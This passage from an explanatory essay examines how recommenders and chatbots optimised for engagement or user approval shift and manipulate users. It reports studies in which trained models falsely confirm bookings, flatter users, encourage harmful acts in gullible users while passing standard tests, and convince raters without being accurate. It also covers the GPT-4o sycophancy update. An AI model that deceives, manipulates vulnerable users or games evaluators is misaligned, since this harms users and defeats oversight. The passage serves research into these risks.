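The far-sighted system got 31 per cent more engagement, with items that the same users would have valued at roughly nothing when they started. It drove nearly everyone to one region of the circle. The short-sighted system pushed users the same way but less strongly, so a system can shift preferences without planning ahead. Penalising such shifts when training the far-sighted system reduced them, but also reduced engagement.

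Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a system that recommended political news. It showed each user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It learned by *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. The five users differed in how likely they were to click on posts from each source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, at first clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people more partisan, as some studies of social media have found. In the simulation, each opposing post made a user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

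The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their leaning, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing posts that they disliked, and the second half showing them left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not try to change the centrist user, because recommendations had no effect on that user's taste. It also used the strategy on four users who were not part of its training.

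A rough calculation shows how changing the user can increase clicks. Thirty left-wing posts would get an average of 12 clicks from the strongly left-wing user. If eight right-wing posts were enough to bring this user to the limit, those eight and the remaining 22 would get an average of 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. By their definition, a system exploits it if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations did not affect what users want. The definition doesn't require the system to have intentions or an explicit model of the user.

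A much simpler strategy, which chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best, earned a similar reward. The researchers take this to mean that Q-learning learns to tamper even when safer strategies do about as well. But a third of those random posts came from the opposing side, so the simple strategy polarised its users too, by accident. The comparison doesn't show how much reward a system would lose by leaving its users unchanged.

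Both simulations depend on assumptions about how users respond. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their model of polarisation is greatly simplified, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive. The results show that standard learning methods will find and use a way to make people easier to engage if one exists. Simulations cannot show whether people have such weaknesses or how large they are.

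### Systems that only predict the next click

Many ranking systems don't account for how a post affects the user's later behavior. The weighted sum that X uses to rank posts, for example, doesn't score a post higher for making the user more likely to click tomorrow, so such a system would show S instead of T. This is a good reason not to assume that every feed is optimized for future engagement, but it applies to fewer systems than it once did. Carroll and colleagues described a growing trend towards training recommenders for long-term engagement, including work at YouTube and Meta.

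Even when a model is short-sighted, the process of choosing it can reward long-term effects, because companies compare versions of a model and keep the one with the best results. Suppose that version A estimates the chance of a click correctly for both posts and shows S, while version B mistakenly puts T's chance at 0.55 and shows T. B gets fewer clicks on the first day, but over a test of several weeks its users develop the new taste and click more, so the company adopts B. B wins because of its error, even though the model wasn't optimizing for changes in users and no one at the company intended them. Product tests often use measures that would reward such changes. For example, LinkedIn's trial of its new ranking model counted daily active users as well as clicks.

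Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated the effect on a small scale in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They point out that a system can improve its predictions either by getting better at predicting or by making its users easier to predict. In one test, a program chose repeatedly between two actions. If it chose "cooperate", it lost half a point immediately and gained a full point at the next step; if it chose "defect", it did neither. The researchers set the program to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should always have defected, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

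They then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs in large populations often learned to cooperate. Each still learned from immediate rewards, but those that happened to cooperate had higher scores at selection, so they were copied.

This also happened without selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learning program that had no competitors and was set to ignore the future cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A program that has been cooperating usually cooperated at the previous step too, so the delayed point from that step arrives as it cooperates again, and the learning method wrongly credits the point to the current action. Setting the horizon to one step therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

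Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site whose recommender predicted which article a user would click on. They assumed that seeing an article always increases interest in its topic, and that people visit more often when the top article appeals to them. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, and users' interests changed faster and further. When the two methods were compared at the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change above 60 per cent accuracy and less below it. This suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

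The mix of users changed too, and after a few hundred steps one type of user typically dominated the site. A system can also change its users by replacing them. A news outlet that runs inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. Its click-through rate would rise even if no reader's opinions had changed.

Selection was much stronger in these tests than it is in most companies. The news simulation ran 20 copies of the recommender and replaced the worst after every ten steps. In the simpler tests, larger populations and more frequent selection made the problem worse. A company that compares two versions of a feed every few weeks applies weaker pressure, but may do so for years. A shift in users' preferences would also have to be large enough to affect the company's measurements before the company could select for it, even by accident.

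### What feeds do to people

Large experiments on real people give some idea of how much recommendations can change them. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans. In three of them, people watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then picked up to four more from lists of recommendations. One group saw lists of four videos, two for each side of the issue. For the other group, three of the four videos took the same side as the last one watched.

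The slanted lists changed what people watched but hardly changed their attitudes. Compared with balanced lists, they raised the share of liberal videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. The experiments could reliably detect attitude effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions, both in the same experiment, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 in a conservative direction.

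The videos themselves could persuade people. The researchers randomly assigned people with moderate views a liberal or conservative first video, and this choice affected their opinions by two or three times the smallest effect of slanted lists that the experiments could reliably detect. In the fourth experiment, they tested the "rabbit hole" theory by showing some people increasingly extreme videos, and also found no substantial effect. YouTube's real recommendations tended to lead from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones.

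These results are evidence against the popular claim that recommendations quickly radicalise ordinary viewers. They are weaker evidence about slow change, because the average session lasted 23 minutes and the two kinds of list differed in only one video in four. Liu and colleagues also can't rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups, or effects of YouTube's older algorithms.

An experiment on X lasted much longer and did find an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The table shows the results for the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

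| | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Have a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Across all the questions on policy and current events, views moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small effect. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other side. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, which fits the algorithm's tendency to promote conservative posts.

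Turning the algorithm off had no such effect. On average, people who moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed held the same political views as those who did not. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram also found that replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed did not change political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it influences whom people follow. The share of conservative posts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who had not. If they are right, switching the algorithm off is a poor test of how it had already affected people. But only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who choose it may simply react differently.

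The new follows resemble post T because they change what a user sees on later days. But X's algorithm need not have learned to produce this effect. It favours popular posts, many of which were conservative, so the change in views could be a by-product. The higher use of X also doesn't show that changing people's views made them more engaged, since a feed full of popular posts may hold anyone's attention.

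A feed can also affect how people feel about their political opponents. In the study by Milli and colleagues, the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose left people feeling colder towards the other political side and warmer towards their own. It is less clear whether such feelings last. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) by changing the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week in summer 2024. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. It moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

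On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group with unchanged feeds. Those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Each change is about as large as the average change in American attitudes over three years. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The posts also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, by 4 to 5 points out of 100, but this emotional effect had faded by the end of the study.

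Gauthier and colleagues found no such change in feelings when they switched the whole algorithm on, perhaps because that also changes many other things in the feed. None of these experiments compared a far-sighted recommender with a short-sighted one, or measured whether people became easier to predict. They tested whether feeds change people, but Russell also argues that the system benefits from changing them. The data from Piccardi and colleagues give that second claim little support.

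| | Control group | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| Posts liked | 4.48% | 5.46% |
| Posts reposted | 0.52% | 1.07% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than other political posts, so X would have had little to gain that week from making people more hostile. However, a week may be too short for a benefit like T's to appear, and a sample this size could easily miss a 1 per cent gain, which would be valuable to a large platform.

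## Does training on user approval teach models to deceive and target people?

A chatbot can sometimes win its users' approval by saying something false or encouraging them to do something dangerous. Williams and colleagues found that training a language model on users' approval leads it to do this, though every user in their study was a language model.

### Training on simulated thumbs

The team began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to a new batch of simulated users, and another language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated the replies on a ten-point scale. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Williams and colleagues explain that they then gave the top sixteenth of conversations a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. They trained the model on those labels and used the updated model for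 the next round, repeating the process until the ratings stopped rising.

DPO needs pairs of answers, which thumbs don't provide, so the team used *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO), which learns from single labels. In simplified form, the penalty for a reply y with a thumbs-up is

L = 1 − σ(β [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − z]),

where σ, π and π_ref mean the same as in the DPO formula, and z is the model's average drift from the reference model. For a thumbs-down, the expression in square brackets changes sign. With β = 1 and z = 0, doubling the probability of a reply lowers the penalty from 0.50 to 0.33 if the user liked it, and raises it to 0.67 if the user didn't.

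Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for the study's four settings, so that no situation came up twice in the same run.

| Setting | The user's situation | Replies per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or hurting someone | 1 | to encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
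| Booking | wants a ticket, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see this | 2 | to confirm bookings that didn't exist, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | 2 | to leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | asks a question that reveals a political opinion | 1 | to agree, however extreme the opinion |

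Before KTO training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations and in politics, where it was already rather sycophantic. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised the team, because KTO can only reinforce replies the model produces, and the model's earlier safety training had made harmful ones rare at the start.

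The model learned different kinds of misbehaviour in different settings. In therapy talk and politics, it learned extreme sycophancy, because users already wanted to hear what it told them. In the booking setting, it learned to deceive, because users tended to give bad ratings when it mentioned the error and good ones when it said that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

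The advice setting comes closest to manipulation because the reward there depended on what the user did. Another language model predicted whether the user would make the harmful choice. Users who made it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot earned more reward by nudging them towards it. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic. Someone who tries a cigarette on a chatbot's advice may well regret it and may not give the chatbot high ratings.

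### Singling out gullible users

At first, every user in the therapy setting rewarded encouragement. Many people with a drug problem would prefer honest advice, so the team also ran versions with two kinds of user. Before each conversation, the chatbot received notes implying either that the user was gullible or too dependent on it, or that the user was independent and made their own decisions. Only the gullible users rewarded harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues call such users *gameable*, meaning that a model can win their approval by harmful means.

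Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage them to do harmful things while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its behaviour towards gullible users was about as harmful as when they made up a much larger share of users. Shown two profiles that differed only in the user's character traits, the trained model gave the harmful reply to the gullible user but not to the independent one.

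A made-up example shows why training leads to targeting. Suppose independent users rate caution at 8 and encouragement at 2, while gullible users rate caution at 3 and encouragement at 9.

| Strategy | Average rating if 2% of users are gullible |
|---|---|
| Caution for everyone | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.90 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14 |
| Encouragement for gullible users only | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02 |

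Targeting gullible users gets the highest average satisfaction, but the margin is so small that a developer tracking that average would hardly notice. Models can still learn to target because they are trained on individual conversations. The way thumbs ratings are selected may also strengthen the signal. If thumbs-down go to the bottom sixteenth of the whole batch, nearly all cautious replies to gullible users would get one. These replies would make up about a third of all thumbs-down but only a fiftieth of conversations.

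The uplift models described earlier need randomised data to learn which message works on whom. This training loop produces such data because a language model picks its words partly at random. Each round therefore also tests which replies earn approval from which users.

The notes made targeting easy because they more or less identified which users were gullible. But the team found that the exact wording didn't matter, and the model still learned to target users when the notes did not describe them as gullible. The team expects almost any consistent difference between the two groups to be enough, given enough data. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has plenty of material that could reveal such a difference.

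They also argue that the number of examples matters more than the percentage, since a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up a tiny share of its training text. This is plausible, but the experiment was also more likely than ordinary use to produce the effect because every user in the therapy setting was considering something harmful. Meta's training set for its chatbot, described earlier, had about 100,000 hearts. If 2 per cent of users are gullible and they tap hearts as often as anyone else, about 2,000 of those hearts came from them, and most were probably for ordinary replies about homework or recipes. A company with much more feedback might still collect enough examples for a model to learn to target these users.

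### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. In many cases the scores hardly changed, even for models trained only with gullible users. Sycophancy and toxicity rose slightly after training on therapy conversations or politics. The model trained to give advice scored as less sycophantic, even though its advice got worse. The therapy model trained with 2 per cent gullible users scored no differently from the original model.

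The likely reason is that the test questions contain no sign of a gullible user. Security researchers use the term *backdoor* for behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Normally an attacker plants one, but here it came from ordinary feedback. The cue doesn't have to match the training data exactly, since harmful behaviour learned on one topic usually spread to other topics in the same setting, and often to other settings.

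A reader on LessWrong asked whether the same tests would reveal the problem if each question included a gullible user's profile. A team member replied that they would probably catch some of the harm but not all, and guessed that scores for sycophancy and toxicity would be much higher. The tests would also require few enough resources to repeat regularly for each user's stored memories.

A language model can also check the trained chatbot's replies to prompts like those the chatbot was trained on. This worked well for therapy conversations and politics, where the harm was blatant, but much less well for bookings and advice. Only the developer can do this check properly, because outsiders don't have the training prompts.

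Newer tests measure manipulation itself, which is much closer to what matters than rude language. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends work that Google published with its Gemini 3 Pro model, describes experiments in the United States, Britain and India in which people talk to a chatbot about public policy, money or health. The researchers record how often the model uses manipulative techniques, and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. But a model that manipulates only one person in fifty could look harmless on average, unless the researchers recruit the kind of people it targets.

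### Attempted fixes

Williams and colleagues first tried to preserve the model's good behaviour by mixing safety data into every round of training. They used two public collections of conversations, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, in which people had marked the better and safer answers. Even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the mix, harmful behaviour fell only a little in some settings and hardly at all in others.

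The extra safety data improved scores on standard tests. In the therapy-talk case, the model looked much less sycophantic on them than before, but it still encouraged harmful behaviour. A developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the fix had worked. Training on safety data teaches a model to answer questions like those in the data, and few of those would have included notes about a gullible patient.

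The team's other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge each conversation and keep harmful ones out of the training data. They tried five versions of this filter:

- a simple question about whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful
- the same question with a list of written principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with rejection above 2
- the simple question, with rejected replies reused as examples of what not to do
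- the harm score combined with the reuse of rejected replies.

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version of it removed the harm or clearly worked better than the others. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to falsely claim that it had made a booking. Instead, the model learned to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in such weather. The judge rarely flagged this. It may be worse for users than the lie, which they would eventually discover, because someone who has been talked out of a trip has no reason to suspect anything.

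Filtering failed in a different way for therapy talk and politics. The judge recognised harmful replies well in both, and by the end of training on therapy talk it was rejecting almost all of them. Yet the model had learned to write them from data that contained only replies the judge had accepted. Suppose the judge accepts both a reply calling a drink understandable and one suggesting a walk, and the first gets a higher rating. Training then makes the model more sympathetic to drinking, and that sympathy grows stronger than in the mild reply the judge accepted.

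Removing every harmful example is therefore not enough if slightly worse replies consistently earn more approval than slightly better ones. Blocking replies before they reached the user would have worked better in these two settings, because the judge could spot most of the bad ones. In the booking and advice settings, the judge often missed the harm, so neither method would have solved the problem.

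### The model's reasons

The team asked a therapy model, trained with users of whom 10 per cent were gullible, to write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying, so they could see how it arrived at its replies. The model had never used a scratchpad in training, so training had not rewarded or punished what it wrote there.

The reasoning almost never led the model to reconsider, and nearly always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good. In one test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully after taking methamphetamine. The model still recommended the drug, reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". Williams and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do.

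Some traces also contained plans to manipulate. A talk on the study, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, quotes one such plan, to make a habit sound like "a necessary evil" and leave out the negative consequences. Traces rarely mentioned exploiting the user without appealing to the user's welfare.

Such plans don't prove intent, because a written trace may not reflect the calculation that produced the reply. The model could have selected encouragement first and then generated a justification, as it did when the team asked it to explain its replies afterwards. The examples are also a qualitative selection, with no count of how common each type was. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found similar self-justification in later training runs, and note that even an accurate record of a model's reasoning can mislead a reader if the reasoning is motivated.

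### How far does the result extend?

The study's weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would like. In the therapy setting, the instructions for the rating model said that the user wanted a reason to justify the behaviour. The model being trained then learned to give replies that earned high ratings. The study is therefore good evidence about what a model learns if some users reward harmful replies, but it can't show how many real users do.

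The team argues that a few such users are enough. People like to hear their opinions confirmed, they often rate a reply before its consequences appear, and they can't see everything a chatbot does. Some may reward bad behaviour on purpose. The booking setting doesn't depend on gullibility, since nobody can tell from a cheerful confirmation that the tool has failed. These points are a reasonable defence of the basic mechanism, but they are less convincing for the advice setting, where people who smoke for the first time are happy about it.

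When another LessWrong reader asked whether feedback training can lead to manipulation or reliably does, one of the team replied that it reliably did in their scenarios, which suggests that it can with real users. The evidence doesn't show much more than that. Williams and colleagues didn't run the experiment on people because repeatedly releasing such a model would have been expensive and, in these settings, hard to justify ethically.

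Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became harmful, even though the team spent less effort tuning the training for them. Preliminary experiments with a different training method gave similar results. The team also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did no more harm than with one or two. They expect better methods to change this. For now, the study provides evidence about replies that are rewarded almost immediately, but little evidence about a chatbot that gradually changes someone over weeks.

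The closest thing to a replication is *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026). They adapted the therapy, advice and politics settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gullible. For each prompt, the model wrote five replies, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the five.

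Targeting was measured as the difference in harm between replies to gullible users and replies to others. In the advice setting, the only sign that a user was gullible was that their message seemed to seek approval. One such user was a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model who was thinking of smoking to stay thin. A trained Llama model replied, "I think you'd be a fool not to try", but it suggested healthier ways of coping to a tired parent who asked more cautiously.

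| Setting | Correlation between a model's size and how much it targeted gullible users |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Advice | +0.81 |
| Politics | +0.72 |

Larger models did less harm in therapy talk and more in the other two settings. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. When they also stated the user's vulnerability openly and removed the clues in the writing style, larger models became safer than smaller ones, much as in therapy talk. Larger models seem better at heeding an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but also better at noticing and exploiting subtle hints, which real users are more likely to give than an open statement that they are easily led.

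Safety training offered some protection in therapy talk. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it targeted gullible users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, while chatbots of the same size with safety training did little or no harm. But Eshuijs and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would become harmful. How harmful a model was before training on user approval was a poor predictor, as were most of the seven safety measures they tried. A test for sycophancy predicted the outcome well in the advice setting, but not in therapy talk.

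Their study also shows that simulated approval depends a good deal on which model plays the user. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate replies in place of the Llama model that had played the users. On a scale from 1 to 10, the two models' ratings were within one point of each other only about 12 per cent of the time. Claude came within one point of GPT-4.1-mini, the separate model that had scored the replies for harm, 82 per cent of the time. The experiments are recent but used older models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, so these correlations may not hold for today's leading systems.

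### Misleading human raters

Williams and colleagues cited a study with real people in support of their own, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method based on raters' preferences, to train models that answered questions about long stories and wrote computer programs. The 150 hours of tests showed that training made the models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate.

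If this finding held up, it would be a conservative estimate of the danger from user feedback. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But a chatbot's users reveal a great deal about themselves before they rate anything, so a model trained on their ratings could learn which tricks work on which people.

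Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that it cut the stories short before giving them to the model. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text wasn't enough to determine the right answer. The reward model was never given the story. The trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time, and argued for it. Since it usually lacked the information to answer and the reward model couldn't check, it could only learn to sound convincing.

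When the critics supplied the full stories, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the sign of cheating disappeared. They had also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. When they made those changes but kept the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original finding seems fragile even apart from the missing text. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problems, which is less serious.

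The original researchers responded in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They argued that cutting long texts is common when computing power is limited, and that real raters don't have time to read a long document for every answer. Their argument has some merit, because a rater who can't check an answer is in the same position as the traveller who can't see that the booking tool has failed. But their paper had presented its setup as standard practice, and a developer would normally want the model to have the text it is answering questions about.

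After the critique, the study is only weak evidence that ordinary training with paid raters makes models misleading. There is still better evidence that a model learns to persuade when it can't give a correct answer and nobody can check. Micah Carroll, who led the study of simulated users with Marcus Williams, advised on the critique, so he helped weaken evidence that had supported his own work. The critics don't doubt that models have an incentive to mislead, and they say that training on user feedback has already caused this problem in real products.

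### Competing for customers, voters and readers

A company may train a model to win over an audience rather than individual users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated three competitions for an audience. Their models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

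For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, using short biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou's simpler method trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. The other method, which they call text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each person thought of both versions.

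They then compared each trained model with its untrained version on new material, and used GPT-4o to check for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback with two models of about 8 billion parameters. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate | Misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation (other tasks) | Populism (elections) or unsafe encouragement (social media) |
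|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons, but most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Qwen's 40 per cent rise in misrepresentation was an increase from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 13. The clearest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number flagged as disinformation rose from about 17 to 49.

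El and Zou's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining results from different models. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained with the simpler method and the rise from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement and a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, come from a single model.

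The definitions of harm also affect the results. GPT-4o flagged a text as disinformation if it contained any number that was not in the source. This caught a post that gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta as 80, when the article said at least 78. But it would also flag a correct figure from outside the source, and would miss an invented story with no numbers. A text counted as populist if it used charged phrases such as "take back", which many human candidates use. A pitch counted as misrepresentation if it involved conduct that would probably be considered unfair or deceptive in trade. For instance, one trained model described a watch case as soft silicone although the product page didn't mention the material.

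El and Zou compared these judgements with human ones on 20 texts for each kind of harm. Agreement was good except on unsafe encouragement, where GPT-4o missed four of the ten texts that people considered harmful.

A repeat of the whole experiment used an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again learned to win. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 18 per cent on average and populism by 19 per cent, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. So misrepresentation and populism appeared with both audiences, while the other harms depended on the audience.

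In one test, El and Zou showed 38 real people pairs of product descriptions by Llama, one from before training and one from after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This is evidence that skill learned from simulated customers can carry over to real ones. The test didn't examine whether the winning descriptions were misleading, so it isn't evidence that people reward deception. El and Zou note that real customers can draw on other knowledge and may punish invented claims.

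It is also uncertain whether the competition caused the harm. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while hardly winning more customers, and Llama's social media posts won more readers while containing fewer unsupported numbers. Neither result fits the idea that models deceive because it helps them win people over. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data don't reward deception, and El and Zou did not include a model trained on randomly chosen versions, which would have separated that effect from the influence of the audience's choices.

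## What have deployed chatbots shown?

The experiments with simulated users don't show whether real people reward a chatbot for flattering or misleading them. Companies have since provided some evidence, partly by accident. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

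In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

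A made-up example shows how two harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. One change adds the thumbs ratings at half weight. Another, such as new training data, raises the flattering reply's primary score to 0.7. The candid reply still scores higher after either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply leads by 1.15 to 1.10.

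| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs added | 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10 | 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05 |
| Other change only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both changes | 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10 | 0.70 + 0.45 = 1.15 |

The candid reply stays ahead after either change alone but falls behind after both, so a developer who tested the changes one at a time would see no problem.

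OpenAI's checks didn't stop it from releasing a sycophantic model. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had no test for. OpenAI put the users' reactions ahead of the testers' concerns and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

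Reporting from later that year suggests that OpenAI also considered return visits when choosing which version of the update to use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

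If this account is right, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped train the model, and their return visits helped OpenAI choose it over other versions. That choice resembles the earlier example of a company adopting version B of a feed because its users click more, though no one trained it to get clicks. Nothing in the reporting suggests that OpenAI used return visits as a reward in training.

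OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is a fair reason to measure it, since people do go back to tools that work, and a chatbot nobody returned to would probably be a bad one. But a count of return visits doesn't distinguish someone who comes back for help with a spreadsheet from someone who comes back for praise.

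It is less certain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced it to giving too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's published diagnosis is more tentative, and neither of its accounts compares HH with an otherwise identical version trained without the new signal. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. So the new signal can't have been the only cause, although OpenAI's first account implies that earlier models had also learned from thumbs ratings in some form. Most likely, the new signal made an existing tendency much worse.

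Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was the default for only a few days, so it can't explain a pattern that ran through the spring and summer. The cases are evidence that a validating chatbot can be dangerous for some people, but without a comparison group, they can't show how many of these crises would have happened anyway.

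OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 with GPT-5, which validated users less and which outside experts judged safer. By October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This should help against flattery that people soon tire of, but it would help less with people who don't tire of it. If the company measured satisfaction by whether people kept coming back, it would also create an incentive to change users, as optimizing over any longer period does.

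### What Claude's users approve of

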